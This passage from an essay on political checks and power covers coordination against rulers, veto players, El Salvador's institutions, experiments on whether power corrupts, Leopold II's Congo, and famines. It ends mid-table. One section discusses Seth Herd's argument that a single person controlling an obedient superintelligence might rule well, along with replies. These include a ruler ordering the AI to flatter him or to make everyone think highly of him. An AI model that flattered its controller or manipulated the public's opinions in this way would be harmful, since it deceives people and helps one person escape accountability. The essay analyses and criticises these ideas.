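If the ruler robs both Eva and Tom and shares nothing, each loses 6. They could save 5 each by resisting together, but a citizen who resists alone loses 7, so neither will resist without expecting the other to. A constitution helps because both have read it. If it forbids taxes that parliament has not approved, Eva and Tom can each expect the other to resist such a tax.

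When the ruler offers bribes, Tom has a selfish reason to help Eva only if he worries about future years. Suppose the ruler picks his victim each year by tossing a coin. If the citizens never help each other, each loses 2.5 a year on average. If they always help each other, the ruler has no reason to target either of them. Helping Eva leaves Tom 2 worse off that year, since he pays 1 and forgoes a bribe of 1, but he avoids the yearly losses afterwards. If he knows the ruler will always pick Eva, he has no selfish reason to help her.

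Black citizens in the American South were in Eva's position. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race. By the early 1900s, southern states had used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices to exclude most Black voters. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted that it could enforce such an order against most of the white population. The three federal branches remained separate, but few people in them had a motive to act.

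Officials, like citizens, may fear being the only ones to refuse an illegal order. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known laws can help officials predict what their colleagues will do. A police officer who knows that the others also recognise an order as illegal has less reason to fear refusing alone. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce law by withdrawing cooperation from those who break it, provided the rules are public, clear and stable enough for people to agree on what breaks them. They admit that they don't yet know how to create such a legal system in a place that lacks one.

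### What happened in the laboratory

In Cason and Mui's experiment, playing the game repeatedly reduced robbery with bribes, but leaders still attempted it at least half the time. Repetition also lets a leader punish Tom for helping Eva this year by making him the victim next year, and leaders in the experiment did target people who had resisted. When Cason and Mui hid the players' identities by reshuffling them every round, people who had received bribes resisted significantly more often. A secret ballot may protect legislators from a president in the same way.

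Letting the citizens privately signal whether they intended to resist also reduced the robbery substantially. A purely selfish Tom would take the bribe whatever he had signaled, so the signals could work only because some players disliked the robbery enough to give up money to stop it. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found much the same results when groups made the decisions.

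These findings show a drawback of Madison's large republic. A country big enough to keep an oppressive majority from organising also makes it harder for citizens to organise against their ruler. Madison thought people with dishonest plans communicate less because they distrust one another. Honest citizens can advertise their plans, but only if the government leaves them free to print and meet.

### How vetoes slow change

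George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) analyzes how vetoes affect policy. A veto player is anyone whose agreement a government needs to change the law. Suppose the tax rate is 80 percent, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own ideal. A president whose ideal is 30 percent would accept any rate below 80, and a senate whose ideal is 60 would accept anything between 40 and 80, so they can agree on a rate in that range. If they also need the agreement of a court whose ideal is 70, the range shrinks to between 60 and 80. A court whose ideal is 90 would block every cut.

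Adding a veto player sometimes changes nothing. A court with an ideal rate of 50 would accept any rate between 20 and 80, which includes everything the president and senate could agree on. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because the distance between the players' ideal rates matters too. More players who are further apart make both good and bad changes harder, which can itself do harm.

Once the tax rate is 50, the president and the senate cannot agree on any change, because one wants it lower and the other higher. Tsebelis pointed out that such deadlock gives judges and officials more freedom, since legislators who can't agree on a new law can't overrule them. It also gives more freedom to a president who acts by decree, so vetoes over legislation may restrain a president less than one might expect.

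### When one party holds every office

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians mostly defend their party, whereas Madison expected them to defend their branch. A member of Congress from the president's party usually wants him to succeed, because his popularity affects her chances of re-election and she may lose her party's nomination if she opposes him. Congress has a motive to check the president when different parties hold the two branches. Much of that motive disappears when one party holds both, even though the legal powers stay the same, and in Tsebelis's terms the two veto players become one.

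In the 1790s Madison and Jefferson founded an opposition party, which let people with similar views coordinate across state lines. Madison had hoped the size of the country would prevent this.

Party loyalty has not always been this strong. In 1974, six of the seventeen Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted to impeach Richard Nixon for obstructing justice, and he resigned after Republican leaders told him that he no longer had enough votes in the Senate to avoid removal. At Donald Trump's first Senate trial, in 2020, one Republican, Mitt Romney, voted to convict. He was the first senator to vote to remove a president of his own party.

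Levinson and Pildes suggested giving powers directly to the opposition. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, so a governing majority alone can't block an investigation. Such a rule helps only while the opposition can win that many seats.

### El Salvador

Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019 while other parties controlled the Legislative Assembly. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press legislators to approve a security loan. They refused, and the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the army in this way. The court's constitutional judges also ruled against his government's detention of people who broke the pandemic lockdown.

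In 2021 Bukele's party won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats. On its first day, the new Assembly dismissed all five constitutional judges and the attorney general, whose office had been investigating government purchases during the pandemic. It then replaced them. The new judges soon ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid it. The electoral tribunal said it would comply with the ruling.

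In March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in a weekend. The Assembly suspended several legal rights for thirty days, then renewed the suspension every month for years. Police and soldiers arrested more than 80,000 people. In 2023 the Assembly cut itself to 60 seats, and the next year President Bukele won re-election with about 85 percent of the vote. His party and its allies took 57 of the 60 seats. They removed the rule that a second, newly elected Assembly must ratify constitutional amendments, and in 2025 they abolished presidential term limits.

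Most of the steps followed a vote, and no army seized power. The other offices still existed, but people who owed their posts to the ruling party now held them. Many Salvadorans thought the result was worth it. The official murder rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 people in 2018 to about 2 in 2024.

### Emergencies

Montesquieu accepted that the legislature might let the executive imprison suspects for a short and limited time to defeat a conspiracy. He also described the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans appointed to write a code of laws. Rome suspended all its other offices while they worked, so nobody could reject what they did, and they became tyrants.

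Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should need a larger majority each time it renews a state of emergency, rising to 80 percent. An opposition with just over a fifth of the seats could then block renewal. The rule would have made no difference in El Salvador after 2024, because the governing side held 95 percent of the seats.

South Korea's checks held in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in. Within hours, all 190 who were present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and he lifted it. Opposition parties held a majority of the seats, so parliament had the legal power to stop him and a strong motive to use it. The soldiers did not drag legislators out, though a special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to, which Yoon denied.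 The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

### How common the failures are

The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings of the world's governments from thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2025* found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. It counted 91 autocracies, including El Salvador, and 88 democracies. About 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Roughly a quarter of those people lived in India, which V-Dem controversially classifies as an autocracy.

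Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that expert ratings of democracy may have fallen partly because experts have become more pessimistic. They looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's defenders reply that these measures can miss a government taking control of a court or a broadcaster. Both could be right, since a ruler may weaken the courts years before election results change.

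### Rival armed forces

A constitution can't do much against a general who ignores it, so many rulers divide their armed forces as well. They create presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army's command, so that each force can resist if another tries to seize power. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice in 110 countries across a fifty-year period and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. Plotters depend on the rest of the military not resisting, and a rival force has reason to fight because it may not survive under a new regime.

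De Bruin also found that creating a rival force can provoke a coup attempt by angering the regular army, and that a failed or contested coup can turn into a civil war. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces from 2013, partly to protect himself from his own army. The two forces removed him together in a 2019 coup, and in April 2023 a war between them began in the capital.

Rival offices and rival armies are different kinds of check. A court can refuse to approve an arrest, but it has no forces to start a war. Dividing an army lets a second commander act alone, and both commanders may still oppress civilians. Montesquieu preferred to connect soldiers to the population by having them live among ordinary people, and to let the legislature disband a standing army whenever it pleased.

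### Whether the public does most of the work

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that Madison's system no longer does much to restrain American presidents. Congress is slower and knows less than the executive, so in a crisis it hands over broad powers, and judges usually defer until the danger has passed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury asked for authority to spend 700 billion dollars, and Congress granted it within about two weeks. Posner and Vermeule thought that elections and public opinion are now the main restraints on presidents. A president who wants the public to trust him may limit his own freedom, for example by appointing members of the other party. They considered dictatorship unlikely in a rich democracy.

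Critics such as Aziz Huq reply that Congress and the law still matter. The House rejected the first bailout bill, and the version that passed released the money in stages and created new bodies to oversee it. Barack Obama ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay within a year of taking office, but Congress refused to pay for moving prisoners to the United States, and the prison was still open when he left. Public opinion also depends on law to restrain a president, because voters can punish him only if he can't cancel the election or shut down newspapers. In Weingast's model, too, people need an agreed rule before they can recognise a violation together.

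Posner and Vermeule's argument is strongest when a president wants to do something unpopular, and weaker when the majority is willing to see some people mistreated. Bukele faced elections and took care to stay popular, and his approval in polls was regularly above 80 percent. Yet by late 2024 his own government had released about 8,000 of the people it had arrested, acknowledging that they were innocent. Innocent prisoners needed a judge who could order their release without fearing the president or the voters, but the Assembly had dismissed the country's top constitutional judges in 2021.

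## How holding power changes what people do

A president who dismisses his country's judges may have been ruthless all along, or he may have become ruthless once nobody could stop him. The argument that concentrated power tends to be abused holds in both cases, but choosing better candidates would help in the first and do little in the second.

Power can lead to abuse in at least four ways. People inclined to abuse power may try harder to get it, or be better at getting it. Powerful people may do wrong because nobody punishes them. Subordinates may flatter their superiors and hide bad news, so that the superiors do harm without knowing it. Power may also change the person who holds it, by weakening self-restraint or making other people easier to ignore.

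| Route | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who go on to abuse power already behaved worse before they had it | Choose different people |
| Lost sanctions | Similar people with the same powers behave worse when punishment is less likely | Make punishment more likely |
| Lost information | Powerful people do less harm when they hear the truth | Protect those who bring bad news |
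| Change in the person | People who get power by chance behave worse, although their risk of punishment and their information stay the same | Limit how much power anyone holds, and for how long |

Researchers can't separate these routes by studying most rulers. A typical dictator fought for his position, escapes punishment, lives among flatterers and has held power for years. Any of the four could explain what he does, so researchers look for situations in which only one of them varies.

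### Who wants the job

For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll a die repeatedly in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but some students reported improbably high totals. Those students were more likely to want government jobs. Among government nurses given the same task, those who seemed to cheat were more likely to be absent from work without a good reason.

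Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, published in 2019, and found the opposite, that the more honest students were the ones who wanted to work for the state. Denmark has very little corruption, so a dishonest Dane has little reason to become an official. Whether public jobs attract honest or dishonest people seems to depend on what people expect to get away with in them. Both studies looked at students considering ordinary public careers, though, and people who want to run a country may differ from them in other ways.

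### Mayors who cannot run again

The best evidence on how officials behave when voters can no longer punish them comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a first-term mayor can still lose votes by stealing, while a second-term mayor can't run in the next election.

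Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) used the audits of nearly 500 municipalities to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who couldn't. Both groups held the same office with the same powers, but the mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less.

Second-term mayors might steal more because they have had longer to learn how, or because the kind of politician who wins twice is different. Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and controlled for earlier political experience. Second-term mayors still stole more, and the difference was larger where voters had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor. Elections therefore seem to have restrained mayors most where other sanctions were weak.

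In a later paper, Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found about 8 percent less corruption in municipalities that auditors had visited before. They attributed this mainly to mayors' fear of legal trouble. Neither effect is very large, and many mayors who hoped for another term still stole. But mayors stole more when they risked less, and we don't have to assume that power changed their characters to explain this.

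### What subordinates leave out

In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. He did it by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other regions. The state gave him a medal, but the region's farming collapsed the next year and he killed himself. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had wanted more meat but ended up with less, and officials who knew what was happening had good reasons not to tell him.

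Powerful people may also overestimate their support. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a collection of research summaries on the forum LessWrong, includes five studies of people who wrongly believe that others are on their side. In the first two, powerful people were more likely to believe this. In the other three, power-holders who believed it got fewer resources, and others left them out of alliances more often, until they lost their power. Such a mistake can therefore bring a leader down, but a leader whom nobody can remove isn't corrected this way.

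### Managers with control over pay

To find out whether power changes people, a researcher has to assign it at random. David Kipnis did this in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972) with 28 business students. Each student supervised several unseen workers, who were in fact fictitious. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the other half could only persuade them.

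*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that managers with the extra powers relied on persuasion alone in only 16 percent of their attempts to influence the workers, against 100 percent for the other managers. This difference is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems, because the other managers had only persuasion to use, and offering someone a raise is not abuse.

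Managers with power rated the same imaginary workers lower than managers without power did, and were more likely to think that the workers tried hard only because of outside pressures such as pay. Of the managers with power, 35 percent said they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of those without. But each group had only 14 people, so those percentages represent about 5 and 11 people, and a gap that size would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty.

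### Leaders dividing money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used real money and many more people. In each of their two experiments, a leader chose how to divide points between himself and his followers, who had no say. These are the choices from the second experiment, where 100 points were worth $2:

| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
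|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Equal | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very selfish | 250 | not offered | 10 |

The selfish choices reduce the group's total earnings, because the followers together lose 6 points for every 5 the leader gains over the default.

The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school. Bendahan and colleagues randomly chose 162 of them as leaders and gave each leader either one or three followers and either three or four options. Each leader decided once, anonymously. With one follower and three options, a leader had a 39 percent chance of making a selfish choice. That chance rose to 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

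Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation for the differences. Sanctions and information can't explain them either, because no leader in any group risked punishment and every leader knew exactly what each choice would do to the followers. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and offer a simple model of how. Suppose a leader gains *l* for each further step past what people consider fair, and feels an amount of guilt θ for taking it. He stops at the fair point if θ is bigger than *l* and carries on if it is smaller. In their model, power lowers θ. A leader who gains 1 a step will stop if his guilt is 1.2, but if power reduces it to 0.8, he will take as much as he can.

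The experiment doesn't measure θ, however, and the results have another explanation. When a leader with a single follower makes the selfish choice, that follower loses 60 points. With three followers, each loses 20, which a leader might find easier to accept. The fourth option also gives the leader three times as many extra points as the ordinary selfish one. Leaders may have been equally conscientious in every group but faced different temptations. This distinction may matter little in practice, because real power also brings bigger prizes and spreads the harm over more people.

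The second experiment added a standard of behaviour by having Bendahan and colleagues ask the participants, before anyone knew who would lead, what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default and 16 percent the equal split, and everyone heard the result. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions in three stages. In the second stage, 72 of them each received two more followers, and in the third the same leaders could also choose the very selfish option.

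Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice, 47 percent of those without extra power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with extra power. The estimated chance that a leader would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 percent in the group that gained power, and stayed at about 14 percent in the other. Selfishness rose as leaders received more power, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would become more selfish by holding the same power for longer.

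Even among the leaders who got no extra power, more than half broke their own rule at least once. Each had only one follower, but that follower could do nothing about it.

### Whether good character helps

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked whether power affects everyone in the same way. They measured moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring and generous matters to a person's sense of self. In a survey of 173 working adults, people who felt more powerful acted with more self-interest at work if their moral identity was weak, but not if it was strong.

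They then ran an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and the rest wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to 10 points from a pool of 500 shared with others. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but the pool could run out. Feeling powerful seemed to make students act more in line with their moral identity. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

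Bendahan and colleagues expected a similar result but didn't find it. More honest leaders behaved better at the start, but extra power worsened their behaviour about as much as anybody else's. The two experiments measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues had people remember having power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave them some. If giving people power is closer to real life, then choosing honest leaders leads to better behaviour at first but does little to stop power from making it worse.

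Testosterone may also influence how power changes people. Bendahan and colleagues found that power affected leaders with high testosterone roughly twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) reported that power increased the entitled, exploitative side of narcissism in people with high testosterone. These findings are tentative, because it takes large samples to estimate such interactions reliably.

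People with power also seem to treat others worse when they feel looked down on. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes an experiment in which students took either a high-status role as an "idea producer" or a low-status role as a "worker", and chose tasks for another student to perform. Those who had power over their partner but low status picked the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog.

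### How well the laboratory findings have held up

Findings on how power changes behavior have held up unevenly. Four decades after Kipnis's experiment, MacLellan looked for a replication and asked nine specialists, none of whom knew of one. He ran his own small version with seven students and reported that they almost never used their powers, but he counted only threats of punishment. All four students who could offer a raise did so, which makes the contrast with Kipnis much weaker than it looks. Seven students were also too few to settle the matter.

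A bigger problem is that many researchers asked people to remember or imagine having power, as DeCelles and colleagues did, instead of giving them any. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise this method because participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and remembering power may not feel like having it. They also note that power's effects are not always bad.

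A well-known paper reported five experiments in which powerful people condemned others' cheating more strictly but cheated more themselves. The effect reversed when people felt their power was illegitimate. One of the paper's co-authors, Diederik Stapel, later admitted inventing data for many papers, but *Notes on the Psychology of Power* reports the lead author's assurance that the investigating committee cleared this one.

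The claim that power makes people inattentive has weaker support than textbooks suggest. MacLellan describes an experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park in which people playing professors, the more powerful role, remembered more about an email exchange than people playing students. Judith Hall and colleagues pooled about a hundred studies in 2015 and did not find that people with more power or status were generally worse at reading others. Ki Hyun Kim and Ana Guinote reported in 2022 that a dominant personality explained cheating more consistently than power did, which suggests that cheating by powerful people may have more to do with who gains power than with how power changes them.

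Studies in real workplaces are rarer. Foulk describes one that followed 108 managers over ten working days. On half of the days, an exercise made them feel powerful. On those days they reported treating people worse and thought others were ruder to them. The study's strength is that it compares each manager's behaviour on the two kinds of day, but it relies on the managers' own reports of that behaviour.

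The evidence therefore gives decent support to the claim that people with unchecked discretion will often use it for themselves. There is much less evidence that power has a lasting effect on character. Most participants were students who held a little power for under an hour, and hardly anyone has tested whether the effects fade after people lose power.

### The Stanford prison experiment

The most famous study of power is poor evidence that holding power changes what people do. In 1971 Haney, Banks and Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. They stopped the planned two-week study after six days, by which time guards were humiliating prisoners and disturbing their sleep. They wrote that neither group had been given specific training for its role, and generations of textbook writers concluded that the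 situation alone had made ordinary young men cruel.

Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed fifteen participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners but had not told them that they were subjects too. Many guards thought they were helping to run the study. The student who played the warden had tried out a similar prison in a dormitory three months earlier, and a recording shows him urging a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo maintained that nobody had told the guards to be cruel and that they had thought up the worst treatment on their own.

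Apart from the coaching, the experiment had no comparison group of guards with less power, and it may have attracted unusual people. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements in the 2000s, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one that didn't mention prison. The people who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggression and narcissism and lower on empathy than those who answered the other. The guards at Stanford may have acted as they did more because they were obeying an experimenter than because they had power.

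### Insulation from other people

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's account of corruption combines several of the routes. Most people want some good things for others and some things that are not so good. Society rewards the first and punishes the second. Others see through faked decency at least some of the time, so becoming fairly decent is often easier than keeping up an act.

On this view, people rely heavily on others to maintain their good character, and power isolates them from that influence. Rewards and punishments no longer matter much to a powerful person, and others stop telling him what they think. He may also have done unpleasant things to gain power and convinced himself that they were fine. His worse desires then grow more easily.

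Butterfield suggested that power removes restraints without changing the person underneath. Cotton-Barratt thinks the person changes too, because the restraints helped form their character. Testing which view is right would require following people for years, before, during and after they held power. Cotton-Barratt's account explains why a leader might deteriorate slowly, which a short laboratory experiment would miss. He also concedes that somebody with absolute power would at least no longer need to do wrong to keep it.

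### Herd's case that secure power improves people

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd builds a whole argument on that last point. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, published in August, imagines one person in sole control of an obedient superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human being. Most people find that prospect terrifying. Herd thinks it would probably turn out well, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

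1. Most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm.
2. Past rulers did most of their damage out of fear, greed or ignorance. They had rivals who might kill them, they needed their subjects' wealth, and their advisers lied to them.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use, and an adviser that tells him the truth.
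4. People's values depend heavily on their circumstances, and tend to improve when they are safe, well informed and have time to reflect.
5. So such a ruler would probably treat people well, and become better over the decades or centuries of his rule.

Herd's examples for the second premise include Ryazan and Russian serfdom. He thinks Russian nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money and seldom out of sadism, but says he knows the period only from asking AI models about it.

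Under the third premise, a ruler could make every subject rich just by giving an order, and would need to care about them only slightly to do so. Herd also thinks that most people would rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the risk of a terrible one at 1 to 10 percent. He adds that nobody should call this safe, and that it would be better not to build such an AI until people understand it.

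### The replies

Herd developed the argument in a written debate with another forum member, cousin_it, who thinks abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. As an example, cousin_it cites Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese atrociously during the same years. The example is clever because the ruler's character was the same in both places. But Leopold made money from Congolese rubber, so Herd can blame greed for the abuse.

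cousin_it compares a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects to the early United States, which did not need Native Americans and drove them off their land. Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, while his ruler would have plenty of it. cousin_it then asks why a ruler who could have any companions he liked would choose existing people, with all their faults. The ruler might prefer to create new people, or he might mean well and force his religion on everybody.

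A reader of Herd's article objected that it amounts to saying real dictatorship has never been tried. The reader argued that a bad person will hurt others whenever it brings him some profit or pleasure, so finding a motive for past cruelty doesn't excuse it. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that ordinary people have more empathy than sadism.

Herd's reply deals with profit as a motive, but not very well with pleasure. Abundance can end a conflict over land or money by providing enough for everyone, but it can't end a conflict over people. If a ruler wants worship from someone who despises him, or sex with someone who doesn't want him, giving him another galaxy doesn't resolve the conflict. Herd expects a ruler who isn't a sadist to prefer partners who like him. Many would, but many powerful men in history have taken partners who didn't like them.

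Status raises the same difficulty. Another reader pointed out that many people who are already physically safe still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this worry would remain, but thought it far less dangerous than the fear of torture and death. He said that the simplest way for a ruler to win approval would be to make people's lives better. He added that a ruler could also have his AI make everyone think highly of him, which in his view need not do much harm. Readers who care about Pettit's kind of freedom will find his lack of concern alarming. The behavior of the students who had power without respect is also some reason to worry about a ruler who feels unappreciated.

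Another objection is that comfort makes people complacent. One commenter argued that moral progress usually comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which a ruler with unlimited entertainment could avoid forever. He imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces anything difficult. That child would be unlikely to become the best version of himself.

The same commenter doubted that unlimited time would help. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1 percent chance of asking his AI to help him become a better person, and a 3 percent chance of giving an order that permanently prevents this, such as telling it never to criticise him. The chance that the good request comes first is 1 in 4, even if he rules for ten thousand years. More time makes a good outcome likely only if he is more likely to make the good request than to give an order that prevents it.

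Herd answered that the ruler wouldn't have to change his values, only care about people a little and tell the AI to make their lives better. This claim is easier to defend than the article's, but it drops the idea that secure power improves anyone, so the outcome depends on what the ruler was like to begin with.

### An adviser that can be told to flatter

Herd's argument answers the problem of lost information better than it answers the other three routes. A superintelligent adviser would not fear for its job, and it could have worked out what was happening to the cows in Ryazan. But the ruler has to want the truth. cousin_it expects him to choose a yes-man, as rulers usually have, and then to lose touch with reality. Herd thinks that ordering an AI to flatter you, unlike ordinary self-deception, is a deliberate act that you would remember. In a footnote, though, he accepts that people avoid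 those who ask them painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to ask their AI for flattery.

Herd's ruler is still free from sanctions, and more completely than any dictator has been. He has no rivals to purge, which removes one motive for cruelty, but nobody can stop him if he has another. The Brazilian mayors stole more when they had less to fear from voters, although they wouldn't have needed the money if they had been as rich as he is.

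How power is used also depends on who gets it. Herd thinks that the powerful are modestly worse than average and that malevolent people are overrepresented among them. A contest for control of a superintelligence would probably favour people who badly want to win it. Who wins matters more here than anywhere else, because a country can wait for a bad mayor's term to end but might never be able to remove whoever controls a superintelligence.

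The disagreement about whether power changes the person is harder to settle. Bendahan and colleagues' leaders already had, in a small way, what Herd asks for. Nobody could depose, punish or lie to them, yet on average the ones with more power still behaved more selfishly. So security and good information are not enough by themselves to prevent selfish behavior. But those leaders could still gain by taking from their followers, while Herd's ruler would already have everything. His argument therefore depends less on security than on abundance, and on the hope that a person who can have anything won't want something that requires others to suffer.

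Herd would prefer a small, cooperative group to a single ruler, because one exceptionally bad member would then do less damage. If each member's consent were necessary, the others could also refuse that member, who would again have a reason to care what they thought.

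## What history shows about unchecked rulers

Researchers can randomly assign power to students in an experiment but not to kings, so the closest thing in history to a controlled test is a king who ruled two countries at once under different rules. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and shared power there with ministers and an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, which he could rule without anyone's consent.

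### One king, two countries

In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) used Leopold's case to test a theory he had helped develop, that rulers look after the people whose support they need. Leopold disliked the limits the Belgian constitution put on him, but he could not govern without politicians who had to win elections, and he supported a series of reforms. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and an 1889 law banned employing children under twelve. Bueno de Mesquita gives the king much of the credit. Belgian workers probably deserve some too, since they struck and rioted across the industrial south in 1886, and a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament into giving all adult men the vote.

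In the Congo, Leopold relied on a private army called the Force Publique. He paid its men badly but gave them commissions on what they delivered. They enforced rubber quotas by beating, maiming or killing people who fell short. They also earned rewards for killing rebels, with severed hands as proof, so some cut off the hands of people who had never rebelled, including children.

Nobody knows how many people died, because the Congo had no census at the time and Leopold destroyed much of the evidence. According to Understanding Slavery's *Colonisation and changes to Africa*, furnaces at his Brussels headquarters burned the Congo state's archives for eight days in 1908. *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives modern estimates of the population decline that range from 1.2 million to 10 million. These include deaths from disease and famine, and a drop in births, as well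 as killings.

The comparison is better than most because Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, but the two differed in more than the checks on his power. The Congolese were foreigners whom many Europeans thought inferior, and Leopold never visited them. They also lived among wild rubber vines, which the demand for tyres had made very profitable. Even without a parliament to check him, Leopold might have treated Belgians far better than he treated the Congolese.

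Bueno de Mesquita tries to isolate the effect of racism by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese officer who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu quickly ended competitive elections, depended on a small circle of supporters and looted the state. His career shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without despising its people as a race. But racism may still have made Leopold's rule worse, since Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu. Mobutu also took over a country that Leopold and the Belgians had already shaped.

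The neighboring French colony fits the theory less easily. France was a republic with an elected parliament, yet around 1900 it copied Leopold's system by granting huge areas to private companies, whose agents took hostages to make people collect rubber. Africans in the colony could not vote in French elections, so the parliament in Paris had little reason to protect them unless somebody in Europe took up their cause.

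Edmund Morel, a clerk at a shipping company, noticed that ships came from Leopold's Congo full of rubber and ivory but took back mostly weapons, and he inferred that nobody was paying the workers. Pallotta (2026) describes European missionaries as the driving force behind Belgium's takeover of the colony in 1908. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the Belgian government also ruled badly, but much less badly than Leopold had.

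### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers hardly ever go hungry in a famine, so an unelected ruler may have little to lose. An elected government has to face the voters, and newspapers and opposition politicians will warn it that people are starving while there is still time to help. Sen's main example was India, where a famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, killed perhaps 2 to 3 million people. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947.

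Critics have proposed several exceptions to Amartya Sen's claim that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy. Bangladesh elected its government a year before the famine of 1974, which killed 26,000 people by that government's count and more than a million by some other estimates. People also died of hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not functioning democracies, or that the smaller crises were not famines. But if a famine is enough to show that a democracy was not functioning, the claim is true by definition and is not evidence that democracy prevents famine. A safer claim is that famines killing hundreds of thousands of people have been very rare under elected governments with a free press.

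Elections also seem to prevent sudden disasters better than slow ones. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that ordinary hunger and disease would have killed nearly 4 million fewer Indians each year if India had had China's lower death rates. At that rate, those extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's great famine every eight years. Newspapers report a famine more readily than the deaths of children from diarrhoea every year.

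The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest in history. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths. They calculated that even after the state had taken its share, the countryside had, on average, almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. They found that more people died in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years.

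Their explanation is that the state decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, using past harvests, and took a larger share from fertile regions. Suppose it plans to leave everyone with 250 kilograms of grain, and then the harvest falls by 30 percent everywhere:

| Kilograms per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Amount the state plans to take | 250 | 50 |
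| Actual harvest | 350 | 210 |
| Left after the state takes the planned amount | 100 | 160 |

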